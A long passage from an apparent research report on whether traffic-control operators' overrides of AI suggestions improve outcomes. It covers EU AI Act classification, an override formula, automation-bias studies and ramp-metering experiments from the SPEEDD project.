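The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights accordingly as high-risk, though they appeared in May, two months before the new definition became law. A ramp meter is a traffic light, so AI that sets its rate automatically would probably be high-risk too. A simple formula such as ALINEA may not be covered, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

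The same guidelines treat a platform that analyses traffic flow but "does not directly trigger changes" as outside the category. Software that suggests a specific response plan falls somewhere between these examples, because it changes nothing by itself but does more than analyse. The guidelines' electricity examples don't settle the matter:

- A tool that warns a control centre of a possible outage is not high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options.
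- A tool that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown procedures is high-risk.

The Act has an exemption for AI that only does preparatory work for an assessment, but the European Commission writes that it doesn't cover systems that produce a specific recommendation. If a suggestion system counts as a safety component, an operator's approval of each plan won't qualify it for this exemption.

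The draft also limits the category to organisations that a national government has identified as critical entities under a separate EU law. A town council for which traffic management is a minor task would generally fall outside the category, so the same software could be high-risk on a national motorway but not in a small town.

If regulators follow the flow-analysis example, the oversight duties would apply to automatic control but might not apply to suggestions made to an operator. That would be odd, since automation bias is a particular danger when people act on suggestions. A road authority could even avoid the duties by keeping an approval button that operators press without checking the suggestion, which is close to the loophole Wilson and colleagues warn about.

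The high-risk duties are not yet in force, because the 2026 regulation moved their start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A state road authority that installed a high-risk system in 2025 therefore has until August 2030 if the design stays the same. A private toll-road company with a system built for private operators might never have to comply.

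Organisations that provide or use AI must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it, whether or not the system is high-risk. Since July 2026, the European Union has been explicit that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

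## When an override improves the result

Giving an operator the final say produces more right actions only if their overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce. Reliability, p, is the share of the software's suggestions that are right. The correction rate, h, is the share of wrong suggestions that the operator replaces with a right action. The false override rate, f, is the share of right suggestions that the operator replaces with a wrong action.

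The final action is right if the software was right and the operator left the suggestion alone, which has a probability of p(1 − f). It is also right if the software was wrong and the operator corrected it, which has a probability of (1 − p)h. Together these give:

$$P(\text{right}) = p(1-f) + (1-p)h$$

The software alone is right with probability p. Subtracting p leaves (1 − p)h − pf, so overriding helps only if

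$$(1-p)h > pf$$

Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions and 95% of them are right. An operator with h = 0.6 corrects 30 of the 50 wrong ones. If f = 0.02, the operator also spoils 19 of the 950 right ones, and 96.1% of the final actions are right. If f = 0.04, the operator spoils 38, and only 94.2% are right, which is worse than the software alone. The operator still corrects most of the software's mistakes in this case, and could easily believe that the overrides were helping.

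Dividing both sides of the condition by ph shows how large f can be relative to h:

$$\frac{f}{h} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Reliability, p | f/h must be below | Highest f if h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | No limit |
| 0.81 | 0.23 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.6% |

With four possible actions, software that guesses at random has a reliability of 0.25. An operator who ignores it and also guesses corrects 25% of its mistakes (h = 0.25) and spoils 75% of its right suggestions (f = 0.75). The ratio f/h is then exactly 3, which is the break-even point at that reliability, so anyone who does better than guessing improves the result. At a reliability of 0.99, an operator who corrects 60% of the software's mistakes can spoil no more than about one right suggestion in 165 before the overrides make the result worse. An operator whose overrides helped when the software was new may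 therefore do harm after it improves, even if the operator is no worse at the job.

### When there are several other actions

Rejecting a wrong suggestion counts towards the correction rate, h, only if the operator then picks a right action. If the only choice is whether to hold cars on a ramp, rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. If there are four response plans and only one is right, the operator still has to choose among three. An operator who spots 90% of the wrong suggestions but then guesses among the other plans has an h of only 0.3. At a reliability of 0.95, f would then have to stay below 1.6%, instead of 3.2%, for overrides to improve the result.

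If only one plan is right, rejecting it is a mistake whatever the operator chooses instead. When the suggested plan is wrong, the operator needs help spotting the error and finding a replacement. Help with finding a replacement, such as a ranked list of alternatives, matters more when there are more options.

### Unequal errors and the cost of waiting

Mistakes don't all cost the same. Let B be the average benefit of correcting a wrong suggestion, L the average loss from a false override, and D the average cost of waiting for the operator's answer. Approval is then worthwhile if

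$$(1-p)hB > pfL + D$$

An operator who reviews 1,000 suggestions might correct 30 wrong ones and override 38 right ones. Fewer of the final actions are then right than if the operator had accepted every suggestion. But if each correction saves 200 vehicle-minutes and each false override wastes 100, the operator saves 6,000 vehicle-minutes and wastes 3,800, for a net saving of 2,200.

However, traffic also waits while the operator checks suggestions that turn out to be fine. If the wait averages 3 vehicle-minutes per suggestion, the total is 3,000 vehicle-minutes, and overall delay would have been lower without the approval step. With a veto instead of approval, D is close to zero, but B is smaller because the correction comes later.

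Vehicle-minutes do not measure safety. If a wrong suggestion could send drivers towards a crash, B might be large enough to justify a slow check on every suggestion of that type.

### Why people miss wrong suggestions

Automation bias lowers the correction rate. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, explains that researchers usually divide the mistakes this bias causes into two types. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong suggestion, and an omission error by missing a problem because the software gave no alert. The formula covers only commission errors, because an operator can't override a suggestion that never appeared.

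*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who don't look at contrary evidence they could easily check from people who know about the evidence and follow the software anyway. Putting the camera picture beside the suggestion might help an operator who wouldn't otherwise look, but it would do little for one who had already seen the queue and still trusted the software.

The effect can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

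With these figures and p = 0.7 for the last 40 cases, the formula gives the inexperienced readers a score of about 62%, worse than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. The very experienced readers score 71%, so their overrides helped slightly. If the software had been 95% reliable, the same rates would give the very experienced readers only about 80%, though they would probably have overridden better suggestions less often.

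Screen design matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. SPEEDD's designers may have lowered h this way by moving the metering limits to a pop-up window. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Conti (2026) concludes that explanations, a popular remedy, are often not enough and that getting people to verify suggestions themselves works better. In a control room, this would add to the delay.

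Making people more sceptical can raise f along with h, so it isn't a complete answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect advice less often than the public did (3.9% against 9.0%) but were apparently no more willing to accept correct advice. Training that helps operators catch bad suggestions may therefore leave false overrides as common as before.

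### When two judges are better than one

An operator and a piece of software are in effect two judges of the same traffic, and psychologists have studied when two judges do better than one. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which contained a faint target. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The results fitted a model in which the two people tell each other how confident they are:

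$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here s is sensitivity, a measure of how well someone detects the target. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. A pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 reaches 1.27 together, but a pair with 1 and 0.3 reaches only 0.92. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly adding visual noise to one person's display. Below the 41% limit, most of the pairs' results were worse than the better member's own score.

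In a version of the experiment that resembles a control room more closely, the pairs couldn't discuss anything. When they disagreed, a computer randomly picked one of them to decide, and that person knew both answers. These pairs did no better than their better member. An operator who sees only a suggestion, with no sign of how confident the software is, has much the same information as the person picked to decide.

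Confidence can also mislead. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that confidence followed the answer most people would give, whether or not it was correct. The study paired people who never met and took the answer given with more confidence. On a faint-target task, this rule was right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair. But on comparisons of lines and shapes that most people got wrong, it was right only 19.9% of the time, against 26.6% for the better member.

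Koriat also applied the rule to two answers that the same person gave a week apart. Where most people were right, choosing the more confident answer instead of the less confident one gained 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for answers from two different people. The gain was smaller because one person's answers are much less independent of each other. Software that learns from operators' past decisions may have a similar weakness when used as a second judge.

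Even without such training, an operator and the software often use data from the same loop detectors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat AI advice as independent of their own information when the two share evidence. Operators who make this mistake will be too reassured when the software's suggestion matches their own judgement.

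Overrides are most promising when the operator has information that the software lacks. In the Grenoble control room, Morar saw the automatic obstacle detector raise repeated alerts about a vehicle that was at the roadside for scheduled maintenance. The operators had known about the work in advance but had no way to enter it into the software.

### Is a poor aid worse than none?

The override formula compares the operator and software working together against the software alone. A road authority deciding whether to install the software also needs to compare the pair against the operator alone. In the best-known analysis, Wickens and Dixon (2007) gathered 35 such comparisons from 16 studies of imperfect automation. They scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%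 reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), below which an aid was more likely to harm performance than to help.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They left out several studies that lacked a proper comparison and added three others. Their crossover was 65%, but with an interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm, and without those two there would have been no crossover to estimate. Both came from one research group using very similar tasks.

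The 70% figure is therefore a rough warning rather than a pass-or-fail standard for traffic systems. In air traffic control, the closest task in the data, an aid that was right 67% of the time made almost no difference to certified controllers, while one that was right 75% of the time helped them moderately.

Reliability also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues examined whether the FAA's software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was good enough. Its reliability was above the whole interval when they included many cases in which it correctly gave no alert, and below the whole interval when they left those cases out. A road system could likewise look very reliable if the count included every quiet night on which it correctly suggested nothing.

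According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…*, people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Later reviews of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were the better judges (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of these systems the person made the final decision, as an operator does.

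Whether overrides improve the result depends on more than the AI's reliability. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, so their overrides made the result worse. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. By the override formula, the participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes on this task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

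The same team's later review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is run and updated by AI agents. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Having people and AI handle different parts of the work was associated with better results. That fits hybrid operation, but the review excluded rule-based and simple predictive aids, which include many traffic systems.

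*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments in the 2024 review may underestimate how well people and AI perform together, because participants often had no chance to learn from outcomes. The criticism is fair, but it may matter little for control rooms, where operators seldom find out what a rejected plan would have done.

Averages also hide differences between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When the judges overrode it, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm and 10% performed better. If operators vary as much, one rule for the whole control room will suit some of them badly.

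### Why the log can't settle it

Laboratory studies of ramp metering can measure h and f because the researchers know the right answer, which a control room's log doesn't contain. Suppose that traffic loses an average of 200 vehicle-hours in incidents where the operator accepts the plan and 500 where the operator overrides it. Operators tend to override in unusual cases, which may be worse from the start, so this difference doesn't show that the overrides did harm. The log would be the same whether the rejected plans would have led to a loss of 600 vehicle-hours, in which case the overrides saved 100 per incident on average, or 400, in which case they added 100.

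The number of overrides doesn't show whether they improved the result. If 95% of 1,000 suggestions are right, an operator who corrects 30 wrong ones and spoils 19 right ones makes 49 overrides and raises the share of right decisions to 96.1%. An operator who corrects 11 and spoils 38 also makes 49 overrides but lowers the share to 92.3%.

Statisticians call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess either the person or the machine on cases without an outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is even harder if the decision maker saw something that the data don't record. An operator who has seen the camera picture or taken a phone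 call is in that position.

### Three ways to recover the missing comparison

Researchers can replay the recorded traffic in a simulator and run both the rejected suggestion and the operator's action. They can do this safely for every override. But the recording already includes the effects of the operator's action. FAA engineers had this problem when they replayed flights over the Washington area. Controllers had resolved most conflicts before they happened, so the engineers had to shift the flights in time to create new ones.

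Replaying a rejected suggestion in a road simulator requires a prediction of how many drivers would have obeyed a sign that was never lit. If the software used the same simulator to choose its suggestion, the replay will tend to favour that suggestion because it repeats the model's omissions, such as a missing school.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomly choosing the cases in which a decision maker sees the AI's recommendation. A road authority could randomly choose the days on which the software needs an operator's approval, and let it act directly on the others. Comparing the two sets of days would measure the full effect of requiring approval, including delay, without anyone having to judge individual overrides. Randomizing whole days is better than randomizing single decisions, because a queue caused by one decision affects the next.

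The main obstacle to testing whether overrides improve results is the number of cases needed. Reliably detecting a rise from 95% to 96.1% right would take about 5,500 decisions in each group, even if the decisions were independent and someone could mark each one right or wrong. Ramp meters produce that many quickly, but a control room that receives ten response plans a day would need three years to fill both groups. Randomising only the cases where the operator and the software disagree, and carrying out the software's plan in half of them, would be more efficient. However, that would mean deliberately doing something an operator had just rejected, which is hard to defend unless both options are clearly safe.

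**Expert review** suits rare and serious incidents better than simulation does. Experienced operators can judge the software's action and the human operator's action without knowing which is which, using camera recordings and call notes that a simulator would ignore. They should see only what was known at the time, since knowing how the incident ended would bias their judgement.

Agreement among reviewers does not prove that they are right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses agreement among experts to help fill in for missing outcomes. In simulations with missing outcomes, the method did best in every case except the one its developers call its failure mode. Koriat's results suggest that any such panel could share the same error. For example, if experienced operators all overestimate how many drivers follow a diversion sign, they will agree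 on a wrong estimate.

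## Laboratory experiments with ramp-metering suggestions

In a laboratory experiment, researchers know the correct response to each suggestion, which a control room's log does not record. Morar ran three such experiments at the University of Birmingham, using screens from the SPEEDD project and suggestions about ramp-metering rates. A 2018 thesis describes all three, and shorter versions appeared between 2015 and 2019.

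The task was new even to professionals. When the project began, the ramp meters in Grenoble followed a fixed schedule, and the operators there could only leave them running or switch them off.

### Accepting or challenging a suggestion

The first experiment used a screen with four panels. One contained the computer's suggestion and two buttons, "accept" and "challenge". The others showed a street map of the area around the ramp, a diagram of 17 ramp meters, and a graph of the ramp's metering rate and the number of cars waiting.

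Participants had to check that all four panels referred to the same ramp and that the suggestion fit the graph, and to accept the suggestion only if both were true. The right action was to raise the rate if many cars were waiting and the rate was low, to lower it if few cars were waiting and the rate was high, and otherwise to leave it unchanged.

Panels with conflicting information represent a fault that could happen in a real system. If a sensor fails or a calculation runs late, the software may compute a sensible rate from another ramp's data.

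Each person judged 32 suggestions, eight of each type:

| Panels | Suggestion | Right response | Weaker students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ramp | Fits the graph | Accept | Mostly right |
| Same ramp | Doesn't fit | Challenge | Mostly right |
| Different ramps | Fits the graph | Challenge | About 1 in 8 right |
| Different ramps | Doesn't fit | Challenge | Mostly right |

Three operators from the Grenoble control room scored 97%, 100% and 97%. Seventeen engineering students also took part, but Morar left out one who had misunderstood the task. The other 16 scored between 69% and 100%. Three of them did as well as the operators, and the remaining 13 are the "weaker students" in the table.

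These 13 students noticed when a suggestion didn't fit the graph, but they usually accepted suggestions that fit the graph and were for a different ramp, without noticing the error. They challenged suggestions with both faults, but the mismatch with the graph was enough reason to do so.

The overall score does not show this pattern. A student who checked only the graph would get 24 of the 32 answers right (75%), the same score as a student who pressed "challenge" every time without looking.

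Morar had predicted this mistake, expecting people to distrust the computer's difficult calculation more than the simple step of picking the right ramp. Eye-tracking data from seven of the students fit this explanation. Both stronger and weaker students looked at nearly every panel, but the five weaker ones spent much more time on the graph than on the map or the diagram, while the two stronger ones divided their time about equally among the three. Two stronger students are too few to prove anything, but the data suggest that someone can look at a panel without checking what it shows.

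Radiologists have a similar problem called "satisfaction of search", in which they stop looking after they find the first abnormality. Morar suggests that the students stopped looking once they saw that the suggestion agreed with the graph. Another explanation in the thesis is based on Bahrami and colleagues' finding that a pair with very unequal abilities does worse than its better member. This explanation seems less convincing, because the students coped well with plainly wrong suggestions and made mistakes when wrong suggestions looked right.

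The operators' high scores are encouraging, but only three took part, and each saw only 16 cases in which the panels disagreed. Two of them made one mistake each. The spread of scores in the thesis implies that at least one of the two accepted a suggestion that fitted the graph but was for another ramp, the same mistake the weaker students made.

A control room shouldn't have to rely on people for this check. Software can reliably compare four ramp numbers, and Morar recommends alerting the operator when panels show different ramps. The operator could then look for faults that the software can't detect.

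The experiment also tested only one part of an override, spotting a bad suggestion. Participants who pressed "challenge" didn't have to choose another action, so their scores don't measure how well they would have replaced the suggestion.

### Answering first and giving a reason

If a suggestion distracts people from other information, hiding it until they have given their own answer might help. Morar tested this idea in the second experiment, with 23 undergraduates who took part for course credit. Four didn't attempt every part, which left 19 for the analysis.

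The screen and the two kinds of fault were much the same as before. Each participant made 128 decisions, in eight sets of 16. The sets covered every combination of three conditions:

- the software was right in either 25% or 81% of cases;
- the suggestion appeared either before or after the participant answered;
- the participant gave either an answer alone or an answer and a reason, chosen from a form.

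After answering, participants chose whether their own answer or the computer's would be final. They never learned which answers were right.

People's average accuracy was 90% when the software was right in 25% of cases and 94% when it was right in 81%. The difference was not statistically significant. People were more accurate than the software would have been alone, by 65 and 13 percentage points respectively.

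According to the thesis, whether participants saw the suggestion before or after answering made no difference to their speed, their accuracy or how often they agreed with the computer. However, Morar and Baber (2017), in *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and write in their abstract that the order did affect performance.

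One result in the thesis may explain the discrepancy. When the software was usually right and its suggestion came first, having to give a reason lowered median accuracy from 100% to 93.75%, or from 16 correct decisions out of 16 to 15.

Morar had expected the opposite, thinking that people who had to justify an answer would check it again. When the software was usually wrong, giving a reason had no detectable effect on accuracy. Some participants said afterwards that the form felt like a separate task. It offered a fixed list of choices, so they could fill it in without looking at the evidence again. The computer also gave its own reason in these sets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading a reason from the effect of giving one.

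Asking for a reason had a clearer effect on decision time, raising the median from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds. The extra 3.5 seconds hardly matters for a response plan that comes up a few times a day, but it would matter for metering rates that change every minute. Morar suggests asking for reasons only when there is time, for example during planned roadworks, and using the answers to train the software.

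### The claim that people followed wrong advice

Morar and Baber write that when the software was usually right, participants "tended to accept the automation suggestion (even if this was incorrect)". This would be automation bias in a traffic task, but the published figures don't establish that it occurred.

The main evidence is the match, which is how often participants agreed with the computer. The median match was 25% when the software was right in 25% of cases, and 81.25% when it was right in 81.25%. A participant who agreed with every right suggestion and no wrong ones would produce exactly these figures, while one who always followed the computer would have a match of 100%.

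Morar also notes that the match at high reliability was above 85% in a quarter of the results, and takes this as a sign that some people copied the computer. But someone who judged every suggestion correctly could also have a match above 85%, because the analysis left out each participant's slowest decisions, about 11% of the total at this level of reliability. A set of 16 decisions contained 13 right suggestions and three wrong ones. If that person was slow on one of the wrong ones, the analysis would drop that decision, and the match would rise from 13 out of 16 (81%) to 13 out of 15 (87%).

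The order of the answers provides a better test of copying, because participants who answered before they saw the suggestion couldn't have copied it. If copying had been common, agreement with the suggestion would have been higher when it came first, but Morar found no such difference. Elsewhere in the thesis, Morar concludes that people who see the computer's answer first don't necessarily copy it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the abstract.

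Participants' final answers don't show much copying either. The median participant always kept their own answer at both levels of reliability. The shift towards the computer when it was usually right was statistically significant, but it must have come from a minority of the results.

People were also slightly more likely to choose the computer's answer when they agreed with the computer more often. Morar wonders whether they wanted to pass responsibility to the computer. This is possible, but the choice has no effect on the result when the two answers are the same, so people may not have thought much about it.

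Participants' overall accuracy limits how often they can have followed wrong advice. At high reliability, about 19% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants gave a wrong answer in about 6% of all cases. Even if every mistake came after a wrong suggestion, they corrected at least 68% of the wrong suggestions. If they instead made every mistake by replacing a right suggestion, they corrected all the wrong suggestions and replaced about 7% of the right ones with wrong answers.

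At low reliability, the same calculation gives a correction rate of at least 87%. So the correction rate could have fallen from 87% to 68% as the software became more reliable, which would be a substantial automation bias, or it could have stayed close to 100%.

Participants' accuracy on just the wrong suggestions would answer the question, but Morar doesn't report it. At high reliability, each participant saw only 12 wrong suggestions, or 228 across the group before slow decisions were excluded.

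### A faster screen

The first experiment had suggested another remedy, which was to put related information in one place. In the third experiment, 24 people aged 22 to 29 compared two later versions of the SPEEDD screen. None had worked in traffic management.

Both screens provided the same information. The older, separated screen showed each ramp's metering rate and queue as bars in a window below the map, and participants had to click to open a camera image. The newer, integrated screen, a version of the dashboard described earlier, showed the bars on the map and kept camera images always in view. The images switched to the relevant location when the participant turned to an event.

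In each trial, the computer suggested raising, lowering or keeping the metering rate at a numbered ramp. Participants had to work out whether the problem was congestion on the motorway or a queue overflowing the ramp, and whether the current rate was high or low. They could then look up the right answer in a table that they kept beside them:

| Problem | Current rate below 50% | Current rate above 50% |
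|---|---|---|
| Congestion on the motorway | Leave it | Lower it |
| Queue overflowing the ramp | Raise it | Leave it |

Each participant made 60 decisions, ten for each combination of screen and reliability (20%, 50% or 80%). As before, they got no feedback.

The integrated screen cut the median decision time from 14.3 to 10.1 seconds. The whole gain came before participants pressed the "Act" button, which opened the list of possible answers. They pressed it after 2.6 seconds on the integrated screen and 7.1 seconds on the separated one. After pressing it, they took about a second longer on the integrated screen. Morar interprets the time before the button press as gathering information and the time after it as a final check. Some participants may have pressed the button sooner and continued checking afterwards, but decisions were still faster overall.

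The difference could matter to an operator approving rates for five ramps, who would get a suggestion every 12 seconds. The operator would fall steadily behind if each decision took 14.3 seconds, but could just keep up at 10.1 seconds if nothing else needed attention.

Median accuracy was 90% with the integrated screen and 95% with the separated screen, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the integrated screen, median accuracy was 95% when the software was right in 80% of cases and 85% when it was right in 20%. Morar found no significant effect of the software's reliability on accuracy with the separated screen.

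Morar suggests that people may trust the computer more when everything is in one place, and proposes using the separated screen when reliability is low. The evidence for this is weak. The result on the integrated screen was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the thesis reports no test of whether reliability had a different effect on the two screens. With ten decisions in each set, a single mistake lowers a participant's score by ten points. A road authority that knew its software was right only 20% of the time would also do better to turn off the suggestions than to use the separated screen.

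Some of the thesis's figures are hard to reconcile. For the two screens together, it gives median accuracy as 100% at low reliability, 87.5% at medium and 100% at high. The 100% at low reliability seems too high given the 85% on the integrated screen and the mean of 84% for both screens. All three could be correct only if just over half the results were perfect and the rest averaged about two-thirds right. The thesis also gives identical test statistics for the effect of reliability on decision time on each screen, which may be a copying error. The mean accuracies, 84%, 86% and 92% from low to high reliability, look more dependable.

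### How participants rated the screens

Participants preferred the integrated screen. They rated both screens on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored out of 100, where about 68 is average. The separated screen had a mean score of 49 and a median of 50, while the integrated screen had a mean of 69 and a median of 77.5. Kibangou and colleagues report 49 and 69 as medians, but the thesis shows they are means.

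Participants also rated the work as slightly less demanding on the integrated screen (52 versus 59 on a standard workload scale), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Traffic specialists had rated the first three versions of the SPEEDD screen. The scores they gave rose with each version but never reached 68. The separated screen in the experiment was a simplified form of the third version, and the participants scored it lower than the specialists had. The participants gave the integrated screen an above-average score, but they had no experience of the job. Operators might judge it differently, since they also have to manage phone calls, sign messages and incident logs.

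### Estimating the correction and false override rates

The thesis doesn't report the correction rate, h, or the false override rate, f, for the two-screen experiment. But it does report the average accuracy and the average match, which together limit the values h and f could take.

A participant could make a mistake in three ways. For every 100 decisions, let a be the number of right suggestions replaced with a wrong answer, b the number of wrong suggestions copied, and c the number of wrong suggestions replaced with a different wrong answer. If A is the accuracy and M is the match, both in per cent, then

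$$a + b + c = 100 - A$$

$$M = 100p - a + b$$

where p is the software's reliability. The second equation holds because a participant who made no mistakes would match the computer exactly as often as it was right. Each false override lowers the match, and each copied mistake raises it.

When the software was right in 80% of cases, participants were right in 92%, so they made eight mistakes per 100 decisions. Their decisions matched the suggestions in 78.25% of cases, so there were 1.75 more false overrides than copied mistakes. There must then have been between 1.75 and about 4.9 false overrides, or 2% to 6% of the 80 right suggestions. The other 3.1 to 6.25 mistakes involved the 20 wrong suggestions, so participants corrected 69% to 84% of those.

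The same method gives these ranges for all three levels of reliability:

| Reliability, p | Mean accuracy | Mean match | False override rate, f | Correction rate, h | Wrong suggestions copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 24% | 0–30% | 80–87% | 5–13% |
| 50% | 86% | 49% | 3–15% | 75–87% | 0–13% |
| 80% | 92% | 78% | 2–6% | 69–84% | 0–16% |

These estimates are rough. Morar again left out the slowest decisions, about 14% of the total, which may have changed the actual share of right suggestions. The averages also have a margin of error. Given the uncertainty in the match alone, participants could have copied up to about a quarter of the wrong suggestions at the highest reliability.

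Even so, they resisted wrong advice much better than the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, probably because interpreting a mammogram takes judgement, whereas here they could look up the right answer in a small table. Ramp-metering operators would probably do about as well only if they had an equally clear way to check a suggestion.

### Whether people sensed how reliable the software was

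According to *Ecological interface design the proximity compatibility principle* (2019), the published version of the two-screen experiment, participants adapted their decisions to the software's reliability without feedback. The thesis makes the same claim, based on the match rising from 24% to 49% to 78% as reliability rose from 20% to 50% to 80%.

Morar answers the objection that perfect checking would produce the same pattern by pointing out that participants weren't perfect. They were 84% accurate at the lowest reliability, so the match could have been as low as 4%, but it was 24%, close to the software's true reliability of 20%.

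That reply doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that participants ignored the suggestions. If they did, and were as accurate as they actually were and chose each of the two wrong answers equally often when they made a mistake, then at the lowest reliability they would match the computer on 84% of its right suggestions, or 16.8 cases in 100. They would also make the same mistake as the computer by chance in 6.4 cases, for a total match of about 23%. At the other two levels, the match would be about 47% and 74%.

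The actual figures were only one to four points higher. The match would have risen almost as much if everyone had ignored the suggestions, so the rise is poor evidence that people sensed how reliable the suggestions were.

Accuracy is better evidence that the suggestions had some influence. It rose from 84% to 92% as the software became more reliable, and it shouldn't have changed if everyone had ignored the suggestions. Practice is unlikely to explain the rise, because the levels of reliability came in random order. But the figures don't show whether good suggestions helped people, bad ones misled them, or both.

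### Comparing people with and without suggestions

To answer this, the experiment would have needed some trials without suggestions. None of the three experiments had a separate group or set of trials in which people worked entirely alone.

The nearest substitute is the sets in the second experiment where participants answered before seeing the suggestion. These answers were about as accurate as those given with the suggestion on the screen. The suggestions therefore seem to have added little to accuracy on this task, which isn't surprising, since participants could work out the answer themselves.

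An experiment from the chemical industry compared people working with and without suggestions. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, asked 47 people to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had procedures on the screen. The other also had a suggestion box that gave the cause of a problem, the steps to take and the exact setting for a control.

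The participants faced three scenarios, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one, alarms piled up while a field worker tried to fix a fault and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating. This resembles a difficult period in a traffic control room more closely than a series of separate questions would. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the suggestions helped people make decisions, reduced their perceived workload and made them more aware of the situation.

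However, the experiment wasn't designed to show whether overrides help. Abbas and colleagues treated the software's recommended settings as the best ones and counted any departure from them as an error. Larger departures tended to go with worse outcomes, which supports treating the recommendations as best in these scenarios. But if the advice is nearly always good, overrides can rarely improve the result.

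As a safeguard, the plant's software also used two models. One calculated an exact setting, and the other, which experts had helped to build, calculated a range. If the exact setting fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range. A traffic system could similarly withhold a metering rate when two methods disagreed, so that the operator didn't have to notice the conflict.

None of Morar's screens displayed the software's confidence in its suggestions, and the thesis argues against displaying it. Software that has used the wrong ramp's data may still assign high confidence to its answer. Morar would prefer to show operators the data or the reasons behind a suggestion, which would at least give them a way to discover such a mistake.

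### Applying the results to a control room

Participants in these experiments had all the information they needed on the screen, and a fixed rule determined the right answer. The experiments therefore tested whether people can check a calculation, but did not test overrides based on information that the software lacks.

The software was also less reliable than a road authority would probably accept. Suppose the software in the two-screen experiment had been right 95% of the time instead of 80%, and participants had kept the same correction and false override rates. At one end of the estimated range (f = 2%, h = 69%), about 96% of the final actions would be right, slightly better than the software alone. At the other end (f = 6%, h = 84%), only about 93% would be right, so the overrides would make the results worse. Participants might also become less careful if wrong suggestions were rarer.

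Participants were under little time pressure. Morar asked those in the two-screen experiment to be quick as well as accurate, but they dealt with one event at a time and no jam formed if they were slow. The first experiment took two to five minutes and the second no more than an hour. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions during a long shift may check the next one less carefully than a student who started a few minutes ago.

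Finally, every mistake counted equally, and no answer affected the traffic in the next trial. On a real ramp, mistakenly leaving the rate unchanged might delay a few drivers by a few seconds, or it might let a queue block a junction for half an hour.

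## Observation and surveys of working control rooms

People in the ramp-metering experiments only had to judge suggestions. Operators on shift also have to take calls, find the incident on a camera and fill in a log. Researchers have watched operators and questioned them and their managers to learn how operators fit any checking of suggestions around this work.

The SPEEDD team visited the Grenoble control room, DIR-CE, in May 2014. Six operators and two managers worked there, in two shifts from 7:00 am to 9:30 pm. Five of the operators wore a headset that recorded where they were looking while they dealt with an incident. Starke, Baber and colleagues (2017) analysed the recordings in *Workflows and individual differences during visually guided routine tasks*.

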